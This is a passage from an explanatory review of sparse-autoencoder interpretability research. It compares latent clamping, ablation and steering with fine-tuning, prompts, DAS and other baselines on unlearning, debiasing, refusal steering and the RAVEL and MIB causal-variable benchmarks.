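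Farrell and colleagues needed more latents to remove more knowledge. They discarded those that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous biology. Clamping the top 10 or 20 to negative values made Gemma 2 2B fail a large share of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The latents came from the same layer-3 dictionary in which Chanin and colleagues found the gap at "short".

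Farrell and colleagues compared clamping latents with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights of three layers to change the model's activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. When the two methods reached similar scores on WMDP-Bio, clamping reduced accuracy more than RMU did on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing, but it harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less. They concluded that clamping latents had similar or larger side effects overall and would need to improve to compete with fine-tuning.

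RMU did not cleanly erase knowledge either. After RMU, the first-generation model answered "A" to 62 per cent of questions, up from 25 per cent. Clamping latents leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it could at most protect a model that users access through a company's servers and can't modify.

In a control that bears directly on whether the latents were causal variables, the researchers kept the original latents as detectors but, whenever one was active, pushed along the decoder direction of a random latent instead. On Gemma 2 2B, this produced much less unlearning and did more harm to ordinary text, so the chosen directions mattered. On the first-generation model, the random directions worked just as well. There, the biology latents seem to have served only to detect when to disrupt the model, and almost any disruption could have worked.

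*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) takes a more favourable view of clamping. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines the role of dictionary size, which Farrell and colleagues had left open. But Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behaviour can persist outside the edited latents, so a good score after clamping doesn't establish that the behaviour is gone.

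### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Setting latents to zero worked much better for Marks, Rager and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender instead of profession. They wanted to remove the classifier's reliance on gender without giving it any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

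Their method is called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). It has four steps:

1. Estimate which latents, across all parts of the model, most affect the classifier's accuracy.
2. Read the text that activates each one, look at which tokens its ablation affects, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

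The first step gave 67 latents, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. The table shows accuracy in per cent on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Ideally, the classifier's output would match gender only 50 per cent of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
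| Trained on biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck is a competing method that lets a classifier use only the similarity between an activation and a list of named concepts.

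Ablation alone closed 86 per cent of the gap in profession accuracy between training on biased data and training on balanced data. Ablating the latents that people chose by reading worked at least as well as ablating those chosen with labelled examples of all four groups. This is good evidence that the descriptions were accurate enough to act on. When the team tried the same procedure with neurons, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

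However, a simpler method can get the same result. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that ablating just 10 latents at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token, gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent for the worst group. Ablating the other 45 latents instead gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies, without using an SAE, gave 93.7 and 89.2 per cent when the classifier used layer 1. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting these words gave only 86.5 per cent, so the success of this method depends on the choice of layer.

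A commenter on the post accepts that deleting words matches SHIFT on this task. The commenter adds that SHIFT can reveal a misleading cue nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing the cue beforehand. That is an advantage, but this experiment didn't test it, because the researchers had built the gender cue into the data.

The simplicity of the cue probably also explains why setting latents to zero was enough here but failed in the biology experiment. Biographies reveal gender mostly through a few words, and latents for those words capture most of that information. Knowledge about antibiotic resistance in bats is not tied to such a short list of words. The classifier performed only one task, so the experiment did not measure whether the ablation harmed the language model's other abilities.

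Later versions of the test mostly support the result. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human reader with a language model and found that a single SAE of a newer design, such as TopK, could do well, whereas Marks and colleagues had used many. SAEs reached about 85 per cent of their final score within the first tenth of training. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 12.5 per cent gain in worst-group accuracy from SAEs specialised for the subject. These SAEs also captured some of what a general SAE had left in its error. Karvonen and colleagues made the task part of SAEBench and added product reviews, where the classifier has to separate a review's sentiment from the type of product. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used the biographies to compare new methods with SHIFT on latents from larger models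 such as Gemma 2 2B.

### Circuits that change from example to example

SHIFT assumes that the same latents matter across a whole task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this assumption on six tasks in Gemma 2 2B, including two-digit addition, science questions and copying a colour from a passage. For each example, the researchers estimated how much each latent affected the answer and called the top 10 per cent that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of latents found in at least half of these example circuits. The researchers left the reconstruction error in place throughout.

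On average, a task's circuit of latents covered only 17.3 per cent of the circuit for a single example. The figure was 41 per cent for addition but 2 to 5 per cent for the science questions and logic puzzles. Individual neurons were even less consistent, at 9.4 per cent. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are much larger components, reached 91 to 100 per cent on every task. Dictionaries four times as large didn't make the latents more consistent on the three tasks where they were tested.

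In one name-completion task, the model is given "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" and should continue with "Frodo". Ablating all 256 latents in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own circuit made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. The researchers conclude that these shared latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents which select the name differ between examples. Someone who ablated only the shared latents and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use latents for this task.

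The same experiments measured collateral damage. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy to zero on addition and by 55 to 72 per cent on colour copying and the two sets of science questions. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 per cent on average. The latents were therefore partly specific, and about as specific as neurons, although the latent circuits were ten times smaller. Whole heads and blocks showed no specificity, since ablating another task's circuit did as much damage as ablating the task's own.

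### Social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Anthropic measured the side effects of turning latents up or down, the kind of edit used in the Golden Gate demonstration. It chose 29 latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, most with labels about social bias, political views or neutrality. It steered at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on questions about medical research.

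The model's scores changed relatively little at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range. The usable range was about the same for all 29 latents. This suggests that the damage at high strength depends more on the strength itself than on the concept being steered, though the study did not include random directions to check this.

Within the usable range, many latents had the expected effect. Turning up a latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and turning up one for left-wing politics lowered it by 47. Other effects were harder to predict. Raising the strength of a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. A user could not tell from the label that the effect on age bias would be larger, or whether turning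 the latent up would increase or reduce gender bias.

The abortion latent raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent that responded to the idea of immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9 points.

Prompts also have unintended effects like these, so the SAE isn't necessarily to blame. In an appendix to the study, Anthropic's researchers told Claude to take various positions on one of two topics and measured its answers on both. The table compares the extremes, in percentage points.

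| Change | Effect on its own topic | Effect on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion latent, from −5 to 5 | 50 | 22 |
| Abortion prompt, from general support for abortion rights to general opposition | 70 | 35 |
| Abortion prompt, from strong support to strong opposition | 55 | 8 |
| Immigration prompt, from general support to caution | 48 | 22 |
| Immigration prompt, from strong support to strong opposition | 49 | 12 |

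The abortion latent's spillover falls within the range for prompts. People who oppose abortion are often also wary of immigration, and Claude has presumably learned this association from text. Some of the latent's effect on immigration answers may reflect this association, in which case even a perfectly accurate latent would produce it. This doesn't explain why the immigration latent barely moved answers about immigration, when prompts moved them by nearly 50 points.

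Two latents reduced bias more broadly. Turning up the latent for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. Another latent, for neutrality and impartiality, also reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy.

The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences are unreliable, and they steered Claude both while it read the question and while it answered. They did not compare latents with ordinary steering vectors. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) applied such vectors to social bias in three other models and found that combining several gave better results than using one, both on the same bias test and on MMLU. Side effects can evidently depend on how a direction is built, even without an SAE, but the two studies used different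 models, so we cannot tell which method did less harm.

### Making a model refuse more often

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, better at refusing dangerous requests. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the latents, fewer than 100, that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped the activations of candidate latents to 12 and chose the latent that most consistently increased refusals on a sample of 250 other prompts.

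They compared this latent with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety, and with attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that prompt. The table shows percentages, and lower is better for multi-turn attacks, which lead the model towards a harmful answer over several messages. GSM8K is the set of maths word problems that Xie used.

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | MMLU | GSM8K |
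|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Amplifying the latent increases refusal of unsafe prompts, as intended, but also of safe ones. Without steering, Phi-3 refused 52 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than of the safe ones. This gap was 50 points with the latent at 10 and 28 points with it at 12. Steering made the model more likely to refuse in general, but no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. The same is true of the system prompt, which left a gap of 51 points.

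The loss of knowledge and mathematical ability is more surprising. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was attempting the questions and getting them wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than the others. Accuracy fell in every broad subject area, including mathematics.

To test whether the loss of accuracy was specific to refusal, the researchers steered with a latent for Western philosophy instead. This could reduce accuracy even more, and in one answer the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The drop in accuracy suggests that the damage came from the size or position of the intervention and had little to do with refusal.

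The results were somewhat better on Llama 3.1 8B, where steering with a refusal latent raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent and of safe ones from 3.1 to 11.9 per cent. The gap between the two rates widened from 57 to 68 points, but MMLU scores still fell by nearly nine points.

Other methods that act inside the model have similar side effects. Attention steering lowered Phi-3's MMLU and GSM8K scores slightly more than steering with the latent at 10 did, and it also made the model refuse more of the safe prompts. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a difference-in-means direction, but they cite earlier work by Lee and colleagues in which pushing activations along a refusal direction also lowered general performance. That result is consistent with the trade-off in Yang and colleagues' larger comparison.

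The system prompt hardly affected the benchmarks and stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than the latent did at either strength. But it caught fewer of the unsafe single prompts, and it made the model refuse 55 per cent of a second set of safe prompts that contained alarming words (for example, a question about how to kill a Python process), compared with 36 per cent for the latent at 10. To limit the side effects, Lee and colleagues steered only when a prompt required it, and O'Brien and colleagues also ran an initial test of this approach using a separate classifier. Steering would then not affect safe prompts that the classifier recognises, but it would still impair the model whenever it was on.

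### Keeping regular expressions out of code

Latents performed well on a narrower problem at the company Benchify, which used language models to write fuzz tests that run software on large numbers of generated inputs. Benchify needed these tests to avoid regular expressions, compact patterns for matching text, but the model kept using them. In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) used latents to detect regular expressions and steer Llama 3.1 8B away from writing them.

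*Sam Marks's Shortform* says the company had already tried better prompts and having another model rewrite the code, and had given up on both. Karvonen's team also compared latents with directions from classifiers trained on examples the team had collected, and the study's subtitle says that SAEs beat the baselines. Marks wrote that, if the result held, it would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem that researchers hadn't invented for the purpose.

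Several things made this case easier than refusal or hazardous biology. Regular expressions have a recognisable form, so a program can check whether the output contains one. The team had also trained its SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, which took only about nine hours on one A100 GPU. A specialised SAE is more likely to have a latent that covers the whole target. The latents could also detect regular expressions, so steering did not have to be on all the time, as it was with the refusal clamp.

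The comparison left out at least one simple alternative, which Karvonen's team had not tried when another researcher suggested it in December 2024. A program could check the code every hundred tokens or so, and whenever it found a regular expression, go back, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and let the model continue. At that point, Benchify had not put the latent method into production, because it was prioritizing other parts of its software.

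## Swapping one fact while leaving the others alone

When researchers clamp or ablate a latent, they choose its new value, which the model may never produce on similar text. An interchange intervention instead uses the latent's value from a second input. The experimenter must also say in advance which word the model should now produce and which of its other answers should stay the same. This makes it the strictest test available of whether a set of latents holds one particular fact, because latents that only steer the model towards a general topic will fail it.

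### Moving Tokyo's country into Paris

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built RAVEL, the benchmark that most later studies of this kind use. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The attributes for each of its 3,552 cities are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose someone thinks that a set of latents $S$ holds the country a city is in. The test goes like this:

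1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the latents' values at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" up to the same layer.
3. At the Paris token, give the latents in $S$ their Tokyo values and leave the others alone.
4. Decode the result, put it back into the model and check whether the model now answers "Japan".
5. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak" and check whether the model still answers "French".

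If the reconstruction error stays in place, the edit is

$$x' = x_{\text{Paris}} + \sum_{j \in S}\left(z_j^{\text{Tokyo}} - z_j^{\text{Paris}}\right) d_j$$

This is equivalent to clamping several latents at once. Each is set to a value it takes on real text, although no real city has both Tokyo's country and Paris's language.

The cause score is the percentage of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the new answer, here "Japan". The isolation score is the percentage of prompts about other attributes on which it keeps the old answer. The overall score, which Huang and colleagues call disentanglement, is the average of the two:

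$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}\right)$$

An edit can score 50 on this scale by doing nothing. The researchers generally keep only prompts that the model already answers correctly, so such an edit scores 100 for isolation and 0 for cause. Swapping the whole activation can at best score 100 for cause and 0 for isolation. When the two cities share an attribute, such as the continent, doing nothing scores even higher, because the old answer is also the new one.

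Editing a model so that Paris is in Japan but its people still speak French is also one of the harder cases. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tried had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable. People in Japan mostly speak Japanese, so it makes some sense for the language to change when the country does. A low isolation score may therefore reflect how the model stores its facts rather than a fault in the SAE. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how well the best possible edit at that point in the model could do.

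### A subspace trained to pass the test

Distributed alignment search (DAS) provides such an estimate. It looks for $k$ directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, that together carry the target attribute. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the swap is

$$x' = x_{\text{Paris}} + QQ^{\top}\left(x_{\text{Tokyo}} - x_{\text{Paris}}\right)$$

If a two-entry activation is (5, 0) for Paris and (0, 5) for Tokyo, then Paris has a component of 3 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Tokyo has 4. Replacing Paris's component with Tokyo's adds one unit along that direction, which changes the Paris activation to (5.6, 0.8). Its component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), stays at 4.

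DAS starts from random directions. It makes the swap on many pairs of prompts and adjusts $Q$ so that the model becomes more likely to give the answer the swap should produce. This training rewards only the change in the target, so the swap can also change other facts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, swapping the continent subspace also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. They therefore introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which also penalises changes to the other attributes. Users can choose how to weight the two goals. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for example, trains MDAS on the language attribute in Llama 3.1 8B and samples pairs about language five times as often as pairs about other attributes.

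DAS trains on the same kind of labelled swap that the test scores, while an SAE trains without labels or swaps. DAS is therefore a useful upper reference for how much a linear edit could achieve, but it does a different job from an SAE, because someone must first name the attribute and supply the right answer for many swaps. If the latents fall far short of DAS, then some directions in the model do separate the facts, but the SAE hasn't learned them.

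A high DAS score does not prove that the model normally uses the subspace. A trained direction could score high by moving information into a part of the activation that is usually inactive, as in Lamsiyah and colleagues' three-entry example. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes DAS as a test of one stated hypothesis under a chosen family of interventions, so a different kind of swap could give a different result.

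### The first SAE scores on RAVEL

Huang and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Llama 2 7B. For each kind of entity, they used 100,000 Wikipedia sentences mentioning such an entity and a dictionary of 16,384 latents. They chose the latents for an attribute by training a sparse linear classifier to predict the attribute and keeping the latents with large weights. They tried every layer and reported the best one. The table gives the average of the cause and isolation scores, in per cent, first for entities held out of training and then for held-out prompt templates.

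| Method | What it uses labels for | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Choosing components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Choosing latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Learning a subspace that predicts the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over activation entries | Choosing entries by their effect in swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, multi-task | Choosing entries by cause and isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
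| DAS | Learning directions from swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Learning directions from cause and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scored slightly below 50, so its losses on the other attributes offset its gains from changing the target attribute. Even MDAS scored far below 100, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the model. But the SAE also trailed MDAS by 11.5 points on new entities and by nearly 19 on new templates.

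Two choices probably lowered the SAE's score. The edit used the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge makes the method less faithful to the model. The other methods don't lose any of the activation this way. The classifier also picked latents by how well they predict an attribute, which Guo and colleagues have since shown can be a poor guide to the effect of an edit. PCA used the same kind of classifier, though, and scored 8 to 9 points lower than the SAE.

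### Public SAEs for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the second of these handicaps by choosing latents for their effect. They gave each latent $j$ an adjustable number $m_j$ and blended its two values:

$$z_j' = \left(1 - \sigma(m_j/T)\right) z_j^{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m_j/T)\, z_j^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

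Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $m_j$ to make the right answer more likely while lowering the temperature $T$. With $m_j = 0.5$, the Tokyo value has a weight of 0.62 at $T = 1$ and almost exactly 1 at $T = 0.01$. By the end of training, the mask either swaps each latent or leaves it alone.

They tested whether an edit could change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 small knows little geography, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and still had only 40 usable cities. They used four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, an ordinary ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research that were also trained to preserve the model's output ("end-to-end"). One of the Apollo SAEs was also trained to preserve the activations in later layers. As a baseline, they trained the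 same kind of mask on the raw entries of the activation, which these studies call neurons.

The table shows percentages for the country edit. "Facts kept" is the share of the model's city knowledge that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation without any edit.

| Units swapped | Layer 1: country changed | Layer 1: continent kept | Layer 1: average | Layer 1: facts kept | Layer 5: average |
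|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| Activation entries | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 | 70 |
| Apollo, end-to-end and later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 | 44 |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 | 64 |

The OpenAI SAE roughly matched the raw entries, and the others did worse. Poor reconstruction may explain much of Bloom's result at layer 1, where the SAE lost almost half the facts before any edit. The Apollo SAE that kept 1 per cent of the facts but still changed the country 86 per cent of the time is harder to explain, unless its edits preserved some of the original activation.

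The averages in the low seventies overstate how well the masks separate the two facts. When the OpenAI SAE's mask targeted the continent, the country stayed the same in 97 per cent of cases, but the model gave the desired continent in only 49 per cent. For the raw entries, the figures were 97 and 48 per cent. If about half of all pairs of these cities share a continent, swapping everything to change the country and nothing to change the continent would give nearly the same numbers. The masks for the raw entries came close to doing this, since the country mask swapped 89 per cent of the entries and the continent mask only 12 per cent.

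At layer 1, the country mask for the OpenAI SAE swapped about 70 per cent of the active latents. This was only 1.5 per cent of the dictionary, because nearly 98 per cent of the dictionary was inactive. An edit that replaces most of what the SAE represents about Paris is unlikely to change the country without also changing the continent.

DAS scored about 94 on the same task, so GPT-2 small has directions that separate country from continent. That score may be somewhat inflated because Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs of cities at random into training and test sets, so the same 40 cities appear in both. This overlap helps every method, and it may help DAS most, since DAS can fit its directions to those cities while the SAE's directions are fixed.

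### Task by task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

With their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the test beyond facts about cities. For each task, they wrote down a simple procedure that the model might follow, picked a variable in it, and predicted what the model would answer if that variable took its value from another prompt.

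When a model adds two numbers, for example, the variable is whether the units carry a one to the tens. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If some latents hold the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

The multiple-choice tasks have two variables, the position of the right option and its letter. Suppose the right option is fourth in the original prompt and second in the other, and the two prompts use different letters for their options. Swapping in the other prompt's position should make the model answer with the letter of the original prompt's second option. Swapping in the other prompt's letter should make the model answer with that letter. A method that can't separate the two variables will get at least one of these swaps wrong.

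The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Mueller and colleagues trained masks to select SAE latents, PCA components or raw entries, so the three methods had the same kind of supervision but selected from different units. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The science questions are school exam questions from ARC (Easy), and the colour questions state the answer in the prompt.

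| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Activation entries | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, letter | Gemma 2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Science questions, position | Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
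| Colour questions, letter | Gemma 2 2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Colour questions, position | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Addition, carried one | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
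| RAVEL cities, continent | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL cities, country | Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL cities, language | Gemma 2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

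The latents average lower than the raw entries in all sixteen rows. This is more serious than scoring below DAS, because an SAE is supposed to offer better units than the raw entries.

The gap is widest on the multiple-choice tasks. At the best layer for latents, swapping them did no better than swapping the whole activation, for either variable in either model. On the science questions, for example, swapping Gemma's whole activation at the right layer always transferred the letter, while swapping latents did so 89 per cent of the time. A mask can select every latent, which should come close to swapping the whole activation. The 11-point shortfall therefore suggests that either the SAE left out something the model needed or training didn't find the best mask.

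The addition results are weak evidence about SAEs because no method did well, and on Gemma all of them were at chance. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama's has single tokens for multi-digit numbers. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for the carried 1, or may represent it in a way that no set of directions can capture.

On the RAVEL cities, the latents were only one to four points behind the raw entries. Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so doing nothing would again score about 50, and more for the continent. The latents averaged 49 and 50 for country, which is no better than doing nothing. Mueller and colleagues state that SAE latents did worse than every other option except whole activations, with the colour questions as an exception. But RAVEL is another exception, since the latents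 beat PCA there by one to three points for every attribute in both models.

### What the shared task added

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit better methods for the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team entered the causal-variable part, with two extensions of DAS. Nobody submitted a new SAE method, so the SAE scores stayed the same while the reference score they are compared with rose. The table shows the results for the RAVEL cities in Llama 3.1 8B, again with the best layer in brackets.

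| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

The new methods scored 8 to 12 points higher than ordinary DAS, so DAS evidently isn't the upper limit. On country, they scored about 20 points higher than the SAE latents. However, Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can compute the variable on its own and so appear to find something that the model doesn't contain. They want more controls before anyone treats the learned features as the model's own. The small neural network did no better than the simple step on these cities, so the gain at least doesn't depend on the more flexible design.

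### Higher scores in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues included RAVEL in SAEBench and ran it on Gemma 2 2B. They tested the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. For each attribute, they trained a mask on 7,000 examples, half for changing the target answer and half for preserving the other answers, and scored it on 3,000 more.

SAEs did better on this test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran it five times on Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12. The SAE with 65,000 latents scored 67.6 for cause and 73.6 for isolation, an average of 70.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The one with 16,000 latents averaged 69.6. The score depends on the decoder directions, since it fell to 29 when Chanin shuffled them.

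Karvonen and colleagues' supervised reference, MDAS combined with a mask, scored 87. If an edit that does nothing scores at least 50, the larger SAE's score was at most 56 per cent of the way from that edit's score to the reference's.

Chanin's reruns also show that the average of cause and isolation is more reliable than either score alone. Each score had a standard deviation of nearly 2 points across runs, but the average had one of only 0.1. Runs that changed the target more often must therefore have disturbed other answers more often, by almost the same amount. Comparing two SAEs on cause alone could favor whichever one happened to get a mask that changed more answers.

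Karvonen and colleagues leave out the reconstruction error in this test, although they normally add it back. Keeping it often lowered the average by about 2 points, probably because the error at the Paris token still contains some information about Paris, which counteracts the Tokyo values. If so, the latents don't capture all of the model's information about the city.

Among the SAE types, Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, scored highest. SAEs with more active latents also tended to do better, even at L0 values above 400, well beyond the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tight limit on active latents forces several concepts into one latent.

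Absorption and splitting both spread a concept unevenly over the dictionary. *C2R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduces both in BatchTopK SAEs, which set the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token. The RAVEL scores stayed about the same, so absorption and splitting don't seem to be the main things limiting these SAEs on RAVEL.

### Editing indirect-object sentences

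Makelov reported a much better result for SAEs in 2024, on a different task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object. An edit should change one property of the sentence, such as one of the names or the order in which they appear, and leave the others alone. SAEs trained on activations from the task's own sentences nearly matched supervised directions, which were computed from labelled sentences.

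The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes the same task but no SAE result for it, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Makelov. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the subject's name ("John") from its position in four of GPT-2 small's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When they kept each head's output whole, they got the best match by assigning position to three heads and the name to the fourth. The model has therefore already done part of the separation, which probably makes the task easier.

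A mask over raw entries also came close to DAS for position. Its error, the squared difference between the predicted and actual preference for the indirect object, was 2.22, compared with 2.20 for DAS and 2.45 for whole heads. The gap between the mask and DAS was larger for the name, with errors of 2.35 for the mask, 2.08 for DAS and 2.82 for whole heads.

The training data also differs. Indirect-object sentences follow a few templates with little variation, so an SAE trained on them can devote latents to each name and position. Gemma Scope's dictionaries have to cover general text, and separating a city's country from its language does little to reduce their loss. But training on relevant text isn't enough by itself. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on sentences about the kinds of entity they tested, and the SAEs still scored below 50. Those were varied Wikipedia sentences about hundreds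 or thousands of entities, which are much harder to cover than a template with two names.

SAE quality explains some of the remaining variation. Huang and colleagues used an early design with an L1 penalty, and in Chaudhary and Geiger's comparison the TopK SAE clearly beat the three older designs. But even the Gemma Scope SAEs, which are JumpReLU models from a well-resourced lab, scored about 16 points below the supervised reference in SAEBench.

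Huang and colleagues varied the size of the edited set for every method and found that larger sets generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. MDAS reached high scores with only 4 per cent of the dimensions. Changing one name in a template may take only a few latents, whereas the country edit in GPT-2 small took most of the active ones. In the country edit, the latents work as a group, and no single latent can serve as the variable for "country".

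The studies also differ in how they chose latents. Huang and colleagues used a classifier. Chaudhary and Geiger, and later Karvonen and colleagues, trained masks on swaps and rewarded them for both changing the target attribute and keeping the others. The SAE score was about 49 with the classifier and about 70 with the masks in SAEBench, but the models, SAEs and attributes also changed, so we can't tell how much the selection method contributed. None of the three studies chose latents by their labels. Even a perfect score would have shown only that someone with thousands of labelled swaps can find suitable latents in the dictionary, and that person could also use the swaps to train DAS.

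## Reading concepts from latents compared with ordinary probes

An interchange intervention needs thousands of labelled examples and a fact that the model can state in a word or two. Checking whether a latent is active when a concept is present is much easier, and a latent that fails this check is of limited use for editing. As with absorption, ablating the latent does nothing where it is already inactive, and if the model's activation still contains the concept there, the latent can't be the model's only variable for it.

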